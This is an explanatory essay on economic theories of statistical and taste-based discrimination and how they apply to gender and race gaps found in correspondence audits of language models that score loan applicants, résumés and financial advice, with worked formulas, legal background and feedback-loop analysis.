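# Statistical discrimination and language models: can inference from biased data explain gender and race gaps in credit, hiring and financial advice?

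## Two explanations of unequal treatment, and how a language model comes to judge applicants

In statistical discrimination, a decision-maker uses people's group, such as their sex or race, to estimate something their records do not show, such as whether a borrower will repay or how productive a worker will be. As a result, the decision-maker treats people with the same record differently. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed this theory in the early 1970s. It competes with Gary Becker's older explanation, published in 1957, that decision-makers treat a group worse because they dislike it. Both theories concern human employers and lenders. But since 2023, researchers have reported group differences in the answers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, when those models score job applications, assess borrowers or give financial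 advice. The differences run in both directions, and many favour women.

### The group gap

Suppose a lender receives two applications for a $10,000 loan. Both list the same income, debts, credit score and years in the job, but one is headed "man" and the other "woman". The lender asks a language model a thousand times whether to approve each application, because the model's answer can vary from run to run. The model says yes 780 times for the man and 710 times for the woman. Since only the heading differs, it accounts for the gap of seven percentage points, apart from random variation.

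Those seven points are a group gap: the difference in a model's decision or advice when only the stated or implied group changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of thirteen models on tens of thousands of paired résumés, writes it as

Δ = [P(yes | male) − P(yes | female)] × 100

where P(yes | male) is the probability of a yes for the male version of a résumé. A positive Δ favours men. If the model returns a score or a sum of money instead of a yes, the gap is the difference between the two average answers.

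A difference in average outcomes between real groups does not measure the group gap, because the groups' files differ too. A lender that approves 60% of men and 50% of women may have no group gap if the women who applied had lower incomes and the model would have given a man with the same file the same answer. Conversely, if the women's files are stronger on average, approval rates may be equal even though the model marks every woman down. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) object to the usual measure in fair-lending work, the ratio of one group's approval rate to another's, because a low ratio may reflect differences in creditworthiness.

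Gaebler, Goel and colleagues met this problem with real applications in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and asked it to give each applicant a hiring score from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than White applicants when only a 5 counted as success, but less often when a 4 also counted. When a 3 counted too, the groups had nearly equal success rates. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have shown whether the model favoured one group or the applicants differed in quality.

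The same uncertainty applies to human markets. Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020), in *Race Discrimination*, conclude that there is substantial evidence of discrimination but that little is known about how much of the disparity between groups it causes. Even with a group gap of zero, the outcome may be unfair in a wider sense, since the file itself may record earlier unfairness in schooling or pay. The group gap measures only how the decision-maker responds to an applicant's group when the file is held fixed, and the two economic theories try to explain that response.

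### Becker's taste for discrimination

Becker's employer cares about profit and also about whom he employs. Let him hire Nₐ workers from group A and N_b from group B, all equally productive. He maximises

U = p·F(Nₐ + N_b) − wₐ·Nₐ − w_b·N_b − d·N_b

where p is the price of the product, F the output that a given number of workers produces, and wₐ and w_b the two wages. The first three terms are ordinary profit. The last is no payment to anybody. It puts a money value on the employer's distaste, and Becker called d the discrimination coefficient. Workers from the two groups are interchangeable in F, so the employer takes whichever seem cheaper to him, and he counts a B worker as costing w_b + d. He hires from group B only if w_b + d is no more than wₐ.

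Suppose A workers earn $25 an hour and B workers earn $22. An employer with d = 2 treats the B worker's wage as $24 and hires her. An employer with d = 5 treats it as $27 and hires the A worker at $25, giving up $3 an hour to avoid hiring the B worker. Becker's encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic* measures the intensity of prejudice by the amount people will forfeit to avoid a group. He expected readers to object to such a behaviouristic notion of hatred, and answered that hatred cannot be very strong if a person will give up nothing to act on it.

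This sacrifice leads to the theory's best-known objection. Unprejudiced employers can hire the underpaid group, make more money and expand, so competition should drive prejudiced firms out. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a survey of the field, attributes this criticism to Arrow. The survey adds that Becker's market would end up almost completely segregated, with less prejudiced firms employing only Black workers and more prejudiced firms only white workers, which is not what economists observe. Hull (2015), in *Tweaking Becker (1957)*, asks why a wage gap persists if prejudice is rare. One answer comes from a 1995 model by Dan Black in which looking for work takes time. If some firms will not hire a group, its members gain less from continuing to search, so they accept lower offers and even unprejudiced firms can pay them less.

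In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker argued that customers and fellow workers are far more important sources of discrimination than employers. He saw no reason to expect competition to eliminate discrimination by these groups unless efficient segregated firms and markets can form. The encyclopedia entry adds a case in which employers can discriminate without losing money. If a minimum wage or an equal-pay law keeps the minority's wage from falling, equally good workers from both groups cost the same.

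For a lender, d works like an extra return that borrowers from the disliked group must offer before he will lend to them, so he refuses some loans that would have made money. Becker's measure does not carry over directly to a language model, because the model earns no profit to forfeit. The nearest equivalent would be a learned prejudice, meaning a group-based penalty or bonus that the model acquired in training and that its own estimate of the applicant's merit does not explain.

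### The rival account: inference

In the theory of Phelps and Arrow, the decision-maker has no feelings about the applicant's group. He wants a productive worker or a repaid loan, but the file contains only part of the information he needs, so he uses the group to guess the rest. In Onuchic's description, the employer cares about productivity and considers identity because it carries information about productivity. He would stop discriminating if he knew each applicant's output exactly, because he would have nothing left to guess, whereas Becker's prejudiced employer would continue. If his guess rests on false beliefs about the groups, economists call this inaccurate statistical discrimination. He then loses money, as the prejudiced employer does, but unintentionally.

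Either account can produce the seven-point gap in the loan example. The model may estimate the same chance of repayment for both files, with something else pushing its answer for the woman towards no, or the word "woman" may lower the estimate itself. The yes and no answers alone can't distinguish the two, because they look the same in both cases.

### From text to verdict

A conventional scoring algorithm is given old applications together with ratings or repayment records, and it learns the pattern that links them. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a language model can rate a candidate without having been given such a set of past cases. It arrives at its rating by a less direct process.

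The first stage is pretraining. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program feeds it a stretch of text from a very large collection, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss for that step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is about 0.1 if the probability was 90%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The program then shifts the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection. The result is a base model, which continues text. If a certain kind of sentence about women and debt is common in the collection, giving such sentences a high probability lowers the loss, whether or not they are true.

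In post-training, developers train the base model further on example instructions with good answers, and on judgements about which of several answers is best, until it follows instructions and keeps to the norms they have chosen. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind the public uses.

The last step is to write a prompt. Gaebler and colleagues' prompt contained the job requirements, the résumé, the interview transcript, a request for a summary of the candidate's qualifications, and a request for scores. The model then computes probabilities for the next token as it did in pretraining, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The verdict is one of the later tokens produced this way. In the loan example, the group gap is how much changing one word in the heading changes the probability of "yes" hundreds of tokens later. If the model writes a summary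 first, the heading can also affect the verdict indirectly by changing that summary.

A gap could enter at any of these stages. The pretraining text contains statistics about groups, but also insults, fiction, advice columns and reports of discrimination. The examples and preferences used in post-training may teach a model to avoid disparaging a group, or to favour it. The prompt determines how visible the group is and whether the model must give a score or a yes-or-no answer. Finally, the user turns the model's answers into decisions. In the Texas applications, moving the cut-off from 5 to 4 can reverse which group does better.

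Researchers can separate the effects of the two training stages by comparing a base model with the instruction-tuned model that its developer made from it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten such pairs using artificial candidates for 177 occupations, and found that the base models' small advantages for female and Black candidates grew roughly fivefold in post-training. However, the base models also hardly responded to qualifications, so their small gaps may partly mean that little in the file affected their answers. Identifying the stage also does not identify the training text responsible, and only one model family in the study, Olmo-3, has fully open training data.

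### The correspondence audit

The loan example is a small correspondence audit, an experiment in which researchers send out files that differ only in a cue about the applicant's group and compare the decisions. Social scientists have used the method on people for at least fifty years. In the best-known audit, which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than applicants with identical résumés and Black-sounding names.

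To audit language models, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of their 801 applications, one for every combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. They changed names, titles and pronouns, randomly assigned each version one of three similar Texas universities, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as mentions of a husband. Before comparing scores, they checked whether these cues worked by asking the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time, though some of the weaker models often gave no usable answer.

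Models are in one way easier to test than employers. A personnel manager who received the same résumé under eight names would notice, but a model without memory handles each request separately, so an auditor can give it every version of a file many times. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models respond to a start-up founder's pitch, combines gender, six origins, education and country of university in 216 ways and tests each combination 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests in a single run of one model. However, the study uses only three names for each gender within an origin group. ChatGPT generated the names, and the study did not check how people or prediction tools would read them. If one of the names also suggests wealth or old age, that could affect the results no matter how often the test is repeated.

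If the cue signals only the applicant's group, a correspondence audit can show that changing the group caused a particular model to change its answer to a particular prompt. Generalising to other models or prompts is risky. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) notes that earlier audits found favouritism towards minorities in some cases and penalties in others. Those audits differed in models, files, cues and measures all at once, so comparing them cannot show which choice made the difference. In the paper's own experiments, the design of an audit could matter about as much as the group.

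A gap of zero is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems. If software deletes names and pronouns before the model reads a file, an audit that swaps names will correctly find no effect. But when Gaebler and colleagues removed these markers from the Texas applications, models could still infer race and gender from what remained, and the differences in average outcomes hardly changed. Other details in the applications had become proxies, which carry information about a person's group even when the file doesn't state it. Dialect can also be a proxy, according to research reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

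The method's main limit here is that it does not show why the answer changed. A gap shows that the word "woman" affected the verdict, but not whether it did so by changing an estimate of repayment or independently of that estimate. The gap alone therefore cannot distinguish Becker's explanation from that of Phelps and Arrow. An experiment that could do so must also vary something else, such as how much information the file contains, or follow the borrowers to see who repays.

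### What the law makes of prediction

The distinction matters less in court than in economics. US and EU law generally does not excuse treating a person differently because of sex or race, even if sex or race helps predict an outcome. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held, in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, that an employer could not charge women more for their pensions even though women as a group live longer. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers set different premiums for men and women based on actuarial evidence.

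American credit law also makes unequal treatment on a prohibited basis illegal, with or without a conscious intent to discriminate, according to *§ 1002.4 General rules* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules. A lender may use a statistically sound scoring system that considers age within limits, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable", according to the commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The ban applies even when the variable would improve the prediction. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and gender to a risk model built on one online lender's data would correct its errors about women and Black borrowers, and that a lender who did so would break the law.

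Under that 2026 rule, however, the agency no longer reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding neutral practices merely because they hit one group harder. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says the rule took effect on 21 July. Lenders who deliberately use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or sex remain liable, and Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued to overturn the rule on 29 October, in the second such suit. The change mainly concerns differences in average outcomes. A lender still has to answer for unequal treatment if its model approves a man and rejects a woman on the same file.

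## Phelps: a noisy signal and a group average

A lender with no feelings about either of two groups may still approve an applicant from one and refuse an applicant from the other with an identical file. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) explains how. It begins with a traveller in a strange town who has to choose between eating at the hotel and eating elsewhere. If the traveller believes that the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time, and finding out about individual restaurants would take too much time or money, it is rational to eat out as a rule, even though the hotel meal would sometimes have been better.

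An employer who believes that women are on average less qualified, or more likely to leave, is in the same position if learning more about each applicant is expensive. Phelps said the belief might come from the employer's own experience with the two groups, or from a general idea that Black people and women grow up at a disadvantage.

### The estimation formula

Let q be the quality that matters to the decision-maker, such as a borrower's capacity to repay. He cannot observe q, but he does observe a signal y, such as a credit score:

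y = q + e

where e is a random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with q. Within each group, quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) around the group's mean, m_g. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is σ²_q. The error is also normally distributed, with variance σ²_e.

The decision-maker therefore has two pieces of information about an applicant, the signal and the group's mean. Suppose he starts from the mean and moves some fraction k of the way towards the signal:

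estimate = m_g + k·(y − m_g)

With k = 1 he takes the signal at face value, so all of its error ends up in his estimate. With k = 0 he ignores the signal and gives every member of the group the same estimate. For any k, his average squared error is

(1 − k)²·σ²_q + k²·σ²_e

The first term is the cost of overlooking real differences between applicants, and the second is the cost of believing noise. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero shows that the sum is smallest when

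k = σ²_q / (σ²_q + σ²_e)

This fraction is the signal's reliability, r: the share of its variance that reflects true quality. Putting r in place of k gives

estimate = r·y + (1 − r)·m_g

When the distributions are normal, this rule has the smallest average squared error of any rule based on the same information. Aigner and Cain's *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977) put Phelps's model into this form, which economists still use.

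The formula corrects for luck. Among applicants who score far above their group's mean, errors in the applicant's favour are more common than errors against, so true quality tends to be lower than the score. The decision-maker therefore adjusts each score towards the group's mean, and adjusts it more when the score is less reliable. This leads to discrimination because he adjusts the scores of different groups towards different means.

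### One score, two estimates

Suppose a lender rates capacity to repay on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants to lend to anyone at 60 or above. Applicants from group A average 60 and applicants from group B average 56. One applicant from each group has a credit score of 62. If the score's reliability is 0.5, the lender's estimates are

A: 0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × 60 = 61

B: 0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × 56 = 59

He lends to the first applicant and refuses the second. If the reliability were 0.8, the estimates would be 61.6 and 60.8, and he would lend to both.

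| Reliability | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Difference | Score A needs | Score B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 | 59 | 2 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 0.8 | 60 | 61 |
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Subtracting one estimate from the other makes the score drop out:

gap = (1 − r)·(m_A − m_B)

The gap in the estimates is therefore the same for strong and weak applicants, so a graph of estimate against score shows two parallel lines, with B's below A's. But at a reliability of 0.5, the lender's decision depends on the group only for scores between 60 and 64. If an applicant from A and an applicant from B both score 75, their estimates are 67.5 and 65.5, and both get loans.

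The lender could also decide without knowing anyone's group. Phelps treated this as a special case and mentioned the Boston Symphony Orchestra, which auditioned candidates behind an opaque screen. If the two groups are the same size, such a lender would pull every score towards the overall mean of 58 and estimate about 60 for both applicants. This estimate would be about one point too low for people like the applicant from A and one point too high for people like the applicant from B.

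He loses little accuracy by ignoring the group. If true quality has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 within each group, knowing the group lowers his average squared error from about 51 to 50, or 2%. Almost all of his uncertainty is about differences between members of the same group, which he cannot learn from the group label. Even so, using the label can change the decision for anyone close to the cut-off.

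### Fairness to the applicant

The refused applicant may well have been a good borrower. With the same standard deviation of 10, there is about a 44% chance that her true quality is 60 or more, compared with 56% for the applicant from A. Hinsch describes the resulting complaint in *Differences That Make a Difference*. If more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons, employers may hesitate to promote women, which seems unfair to an ambitious woman who never considered leaving.

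It is harder to say what the unfairness consists of. If it were wrong in itself for an employer to judge her by a group's average rather than as an individual, lenders would have to give up credit scores too. A lender who uses her score also relies on how a group usually turns out, in this case the people with the same score. Aigner and Cain make this point by asking whether a test score is a person's "own" characteristic or likewise refers to everyone who obtained it.

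Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, accepts that treating people as individuals does not rule out generalising about them. He argues that it requires respect for a particular morally important property that people have, which he explains by drawing on philosophical work about autonomy. Such an account could distinguish the two terms of the formula. The applicant can usually improve her score by paying her bills or reducing her debts, but nothing she does will noticeably change the group average, m_B. The distinction isn't perfect, because scores also depend on luck and family wealth, but it explains why using the group average seems more objectionable than using the score, even when both improve the estimate.

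Phelps ended his paper by saying that he did not know whether most discrimination was of the kind he had described, and that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

### Aigner and Cain's objection

Aigner and Cain deny that Phelps's model describes economic discrimination at all. In their definition, a labour market discriminates against a group when the group's average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity. Phelps's employer passes this test. If he pays everyone their estimated productivity, the average pay in a group is

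r·m_g + (1 − r)·m_g = m_g

because the scores in each group average m_g. Group B earns less than group A, but only by the amount that it produces less. If the employer instead paid equal wages for equal scores, he would underpay group A relative to what it produces. In Aigner and Cain's view, the injustice usually occurs earlier, in the schooling and training that gave the groups different averages.

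Aigner and Cain recognise that their test hides an inequality between equally able people. Suppose two people, one from each group, both have a true quality of 62. Their scores vary around 62 because of the error, so the lender's estimates average 61 for the person from A and 59 for the person from B. In the labour market, members of the lower group earn less than equally able members of the higher one, at every level of ability. Aigner and Cain call this inequality "profoundly disturbing", with the one consolation that it should shrink as employers learn more about their workers.

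The dispute is largely about whom to compare. Phelps compares people with equal scores, whereas Aigner and Cain compare the groups' average pay with their average output. In her survey, Onuchic calls a gap between people with equal scores individual-level discrimination. She calls it group-level discrimination when two groups with the same distribution of productivity receive different average pay. A correspondence audit measures the individual-level gap, so it can find one in a market that Aigner and Cain would consider free of discrimination.

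Aigner and Cain also require the employer's beliefs to be correct. They argue that competition should drive out an employer who keeps misjudging a group, just as it should drive out Becker's prejudiced employer, so they reject the idea that statistical discrimination is a theory of mistakes. Phelps is less strict and lets the employer act on whatever he believes. The formula works the same way with a false mean, but the estimates will then be wrong on average. According to *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025), most later work has followed Aigner and Cain in assuming accurate beliefs.

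### A signal that is less reliable for one group

The employer can treat equal scores differently even when both groups have the same average. In the last paragraphs of his paper, Phelps considered a test that measures one group with more error than the other, and Aigner and Cain developed this case. Suppose both groups average 58, but the score's reliability is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B.

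| Score | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 67.6 | 64 | A |
| 58 | 58 | 58 | neither |
| 46 | 48.4 | 52 | B |

The lender discounts both good and bad scores from group B because either may be a fluke. On the graph, B's line is flatter than A's and crosses it at the common mean. The gap is now (r_A − r_B)·(y − m), so it changes sign at the average and its size grows with the applicant's distance from it.

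Only random error has this effect. If a test marked everyone in group B down by five points, an employer who knew about it could add the five points back and lose no information, as Aigner and Cain note. He can't correct random error this way, because he doesn't know which scores are too high and which are too low.

A score's reliability also depends on how much true quality varies among applicants. Phelps assumed in his second case that it varied more among Black applicants than among White ones. For a given amount of error, this makes a Black applicant's score more reliable, so the Black line is steeper and a Black applicant with a very high score ranks above a White applicant with the same score. Aigner and Cain found the assumption unappealing. The Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in American college admissions, was known to predict Black students' college grades less well than White students'.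 In the earnings data of the time, Black workers also fell further behind White workers as schooling and experience increased, a pattern that would fit a flatter line for Black workers rather than a steeper one.

More recent evidence from lending also suggests that scores are noisier for disadvantaged groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million American consumers to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. To judge how rejected mortgage applicants would have performed, they checked whether those applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at distinguishing defaulters from non-defaulters among minority or low-income applicants. Using a model of lenders' approval decisions, they estimated that the standard deviation of the score's error was 2.2 times as large for minority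 applicants as for others. If true quality were equally spread in both groups and the score's reliability were 0.8 for the majority, its reliability for the minority would be about 0.45, close to the invented figure in the table.

Blattner and Nelson traced the problem mainly to the credit files. Many applicants had short histories or few loans, and neither a separate prediction model for each group nor more advanced machine learning reduced the difference much. So a lender who knows an applicant's group may be able to judge how far to trust the score without being able to fill in what is missing from the file.

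### When noise lowers a group's average

If both groups have the same mean productivity and pay equals estimated productivity, unequal reliability still leaves them with the same average pay. Group B members with high signals earn less than group A members with the same signals, but those with low signals earn more, and the differences cancel out on average. Onuchic explains that this holds whenever pay rises in a straight line with the estimate. Under other pay rules the gains and losses may not cancel out, and Aigner and Cain gave two examples.

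The first is an employer who dislikes risk. Once he has seen the score, the remaining variance in a worker's quality is (1 − r)·σ²_q. With a standard deviation of 10, this variance is 20 for group A and 50 for group B. If he deducts one point of pay for every 20 units of variance, group A's pay averages 57 and group B's 55.5, although both groups average 58 in quality. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain much. Large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, less cautious employers would bid up the wages of the underpaid group, and a large penalty would make it profitable to develop better tests. Wage gaps of perhaps 10% to 30% for equal schooling seemed to them too big for risk aversion alone to explain. The model also implies that group B should earn more than group A at low scores, and they knew of no data showing this.

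In their other example, an employer hires only people whose estimated ability is above a cut-off. Group B's advantage among weak applicants doesn't help them, because they aren't hired anyway. In an extreme version, the test measures ability perfectly in group A and gives no information about it in group B. If the employer hires only people he expects to be better than average, he hires half of group A and nobody from group B, even though the two groups are equally able.

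Aigner and Cain thought this model better suited to college admissions than to the labour market, but a loan decision also has a cut-off. Which group the cut-off favours depends on how strict the lender is. In the example with means of 58 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a lender with a cut-off of 70 approves about 9% of group A and 4.5% of group B, while a lender with a cut-off of 50 approves about 81% and 87%. The noisier signal keeps the estimates for group B closer to the average, so fewer of its members qualify when the lender wants only the best borrowers, and more do when the lender only wants to avoid the worst.

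When a decision has several stages, a disparity at one stage need not be evidence of discrimination or match the wider pattern, according to *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups whose signals differ in precision. A bank that screens applications leniently and then sets strict terms for large loans could favour one group at the first stage and the other at the second.

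In the mortgage market that Blattner and Nelson studied, noise hurt disadvantaged groups overall. They calculated that making the score equally precise for everyone would reduce the disparities in approval rates by up to half. The rest would remain because the calculation left differences in actual default risk unchanged. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to borrowers who were creditworthy enough that lenders should have approved them already.

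Information about a group can also put it at a disadvantage without being worse in general. *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) gives an example in which two groups contain equal numbers of three types of worker, and the firm has two jobs. In the first job, type 1 produces 1 and the others produce nothing. In the second, type 1 produces nothing, type 2 produces ½ and type 3 produces 3. For group A, the firm's test separates type 1 from the other two, so the firm can assign everyone to the right job. For group B, the test separates type 3 from the other two, so the firm puts types 1 and 2 together in the first job, where type 2 produces nothing. Competition makes the firm pay workers what it expects them to produce, so average pay is 1.5 in group A and about 1.33 in group B. Group B's test would be more useful to a firm that had to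 tell type 2 from type 3. Chambers and Echenique conclude that discrimination requires only that the employer have "different" information about the groups, not "better" information about one of them.

### What the model predicts

If a decision-maker does follow Phelps's formula, his decisions should show certain patterns, which researchers can use to test the theory against Becker's.

- **The gap shrinks as information improves.** The average of several independent signals is more reliable than any one of them. If a single signal has a reliability of 0.5, two have 0.67 and four have 0.8, so the gap in the loan example falls from 2 points to 1.33 and then to 0.8. The new information must concern quality, and it must not merely repeat the old. A second score calculated from the same credit history adds little. If the extra details make the signal more reliable only for group A, they may even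 widen the gap for strong applicants.

- **The two groups' lines may have different slopes.** If only the means differ, the gap in estimates is the same at every score. If reliability differs, one group's estimates respond more to the file, and the lines cross somewhere. An audit that used only excellent files would then find a penalty for group B, while one that used only poor files would find a bonus. If both things differ, with means of 60 and 56 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the lines cross at a score of about 53, and group A is ahead at every score above that.

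- **With equal reliability, the sign of the gap follows the group means.** Nothing in the formula favours men or the majority. If the lender believes that women repay more reliably than men with similar records, he should favour women. In the loan example, swapping the two means also swaps the two decisions.

The relevant averages are for the people being compared, not for all men and all women. If the file shows income and debts, m_g is the average quality of applicants from group g with the same income and debts. Two groups may differ greatly in the population but hardly at all after this adjustment, in which case a decision-maker with accurate beliefs has little reason to treat them differently.

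The last prediction also makes the theory easy to abuse, because somebody can invent a pair of group means to justify almost any gap, in either direction. The means count as evidence for Phelps's explanation only if they come from a source other than the decisions themselves, such as repayment records or the decision-maker's stated estimates.

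## Arrow: beliefs that create the differences they predict

Phelps's formula takes the groups' averages as given. If employers correctly believe that one group is less productive, the cause may be schooling or something else that happened before anyone applied for a job. Kenneth Arrow showed that the cause can also be the employers' belief. He presented the argument at a Princeton conference in *The Theory of Discrimination* (Arrow, 1971), which appeared in 1973 in the conference volume, Ashenfelter and Rees's *Discrimination in labor markets*.

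In Arrow's account, workers decide whether to acquire skills, and employers can't fully observe whether they have. If employers expect few members of a group to be skilled, they offer the group less. Its members then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, which confirms the employers' expectation. Equally productive workers may earn different wages when screening is costly and employers start with different expectations of two groups, as Borjas and Goldberg summarise in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*.

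Economists often use a later version of the model, from *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993). In Arrow's model, employers pay minority workers less for the same work, which is illegal and fairly easy to detect. In the later version, employers pay everyone in a job the same wage and decide only who gets the better job.

### Two outcomes for the same group

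A simplified version of their model shows how the belief comes true. Workers choose whether to train before they apply. The cost of training varies between workers and is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so 30% have a cost of 0.3 or less. The job is worth 0.8 to any worker who gets it. Employers see only the result of a test, which trained workers pass with probability 0.9 and untrained workers with probability 0.3. An employer gains 2 from hiring a trained worker and loses 3 from hiring an untrained one, so employers hire only candidates who have at least a 0.6 probability of being trained.

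Suppose first that employers hire everyone who passes. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 0.3 to 0.9, so it is worth

0.8 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.48

Everyone whose cost is below 0.48 trains, which is 48% of the group. Among those who pass, the share who have trained is

(0.48 × 0.9) / (0.48 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

This is above 0.6, so employers are right to hire people who pass. They are also right to refuse people who fail, because only 12% of them have trained.

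Now suppose employers hire nobody from the group. Training brings no benefit, so nobody trains. Some people still pass the test by luck, but none of them have trained, so employers are right to refuse them too.

The outcome depends on what employers believe at the start.

| Share of the group that employers believe has trained | Whom they hire | Share that then trains |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Nobody | 0% |
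| 33% to 91% | Those who pass | 48% |
| Above 91% | Everyone | 0% |

If employers revise their belief after seeing how many people trained, those who start out believing that 30% of the group is trained end up at zero, and those who start at 40% end up at 48%. Even a very high starting belief falls, because people who expect to get the job anyway have no reason to train. The outcomes at 0% and 48% are both stable. Misjudging 48% as 45%, or 0% as 5%, would not change an employer's decisions.

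Two groups with the same abilities and training costs who take the same test can therefore end up with different outcomes. Employers hire group A members who pass and reject group B members who pass, and their beliefs about both groups are accurate. Coate and Loury write that "group identity conveys information only because employers expect it to." An employer who blamed the difference on an inherent limitation of group B would be wrong about the cause, although his figures would be correct.

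Employers also lose. They make about 0.4 per applicant from group A and nothing from group B, but would make as much from B if its members expected a fair chance and trained accordingly. Unlike Becker's employer, they give up this profit without disliking the group.

### A milder case

The fall to zero is extreme because the test has only two results. Coate and Loury consider a test with a third result, "unclear", which 30% of trained workers and 20% of untrained workers receive. All other trained workers pass and all other untrained workers fail, so employers are unsure only about workers with unclear results. As before, employers hire if the chance that a candidate has trained is at least 0.6.

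Suppose the job is worth 0.7. If employers hire candidates with unclear results, 56% of the group trains, and a candidate with an unclear result has a 66% chance of being trained. If employers reject them, 49% trains and the chance is 59%. Employers are right to follow either policy, given the training rate it produces. The training rates differ by seven percentage points, but employers hire 65% of a group under the first policy and 34% under the second. A correspondence audit in this market would find no gap between the groups on files with a clear result, and opposite decisions on files with an unclear one.

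### Why the difference persists

A single employer can't end this by changing its policy. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one employer's fairer standard hardly affects their decision to train, and that employer would lose money on the untrained people it hired. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to intervene. Competition doesn't help in their model, because all employers share the same accurate beliefs. They leave open what would happen if employers began with different beliefs and workers could choose between them. The result also depends on the contract. If applicants could put down a deposit that they would lose if they proved untrained, trained members of group B could show that they had trained.

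Their paper is mainly about a rule that makes employers give the better job to the same share of each group. Sometimes this works, because members of group B see better prospects, train more and change employers' minds. But the rule can also make things worse. In the example with unclear results, suppose that group B is less than 8% of the workforce. The cheapest way for employers to comply is to keep treating group A as before and hire about a fifth of the B candidates who fail. Since members of group B can now get the job without training, the share who train falls from 49% to 44%. Employers hire both groups at the same rate but believe, again correctly, that members of group B are less likely to be trained than before.

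Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. It shows that favourable treatment need not come from a favourable belief, so when a language model favours women or minorities, its decision doesn't reveal what it predicts about the applicant.

### What a language model would need

In Arrow's loop, decisions change how people behave, which can't happen in an audit of a language model. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the applicant is a text file, so a refusal can't lead anyone to drop out of a course. Arrow's theory therefore can't explain how a gap arises during such an audit, but it may explain where the model's beliefs came from. If the training text describes labour markets in which employers' expectations have already held a group back, the model may learn an average for that group that is accurate but partly the result of discrimination.

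A deployed model could start its own loop if its decisions affected enough people and they adjusted to them. Coate and Loury's workers respond because all employers apply the same standard. Separate lenders seldom agree that closely, but they would if they all relied on one model. A group that the model rated lower would then face the same disadvantage at every lender, and its members would have less reason to pay off debts early or build a credit history. But changing that one model would also change the standard at every lender, which no single employer in Coate and Loury's market can do.

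Decisions can also affect a model through its later training data, as when a lender retrains a model on its own repayment records. Generated text can also end up in training data. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), a study of models' bias against social groups, predicts that developers are likely to train future models on text from current ones, which would carry today's biases forward, but it does not measure this effect. In Arrow's loop, the belief that women are poor borrowers would make them repay less reliably. If later models only learn that belief from earlier models' text, the belief survives but women repay as they did before.

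### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if the loan is approved, so repayment records contain no outcomes for applicants who were refused. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the labels, which are the recorded outcomes a model learns from, exist only for people whom earlier decisions selected.

As a result, lenders tend to correct beliefs that are too favourable to a group, while beliefs that are too unfavourable can last indefinitely. Suppose a lender breaks even if 85% of a group's borrowers repay. He believes that 80% of group B would repay, but the true figure is 90%. He refuses them all, sees no repayments and has no reason to change his mind. If he expected 90% of another group to repay when only 80% would, he would lend to its members, lose money and learn that he was wrong.

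A refusal can also make the next lending decision less accurate. Someone who doesn't get a loan doesn't build a repayment history, and short histories were a main source of the noise that Blattner and Nelson found in minority borrowers' scores. Past refusals could therefore help produce the unequal reliability that Phelps's model takes as given.

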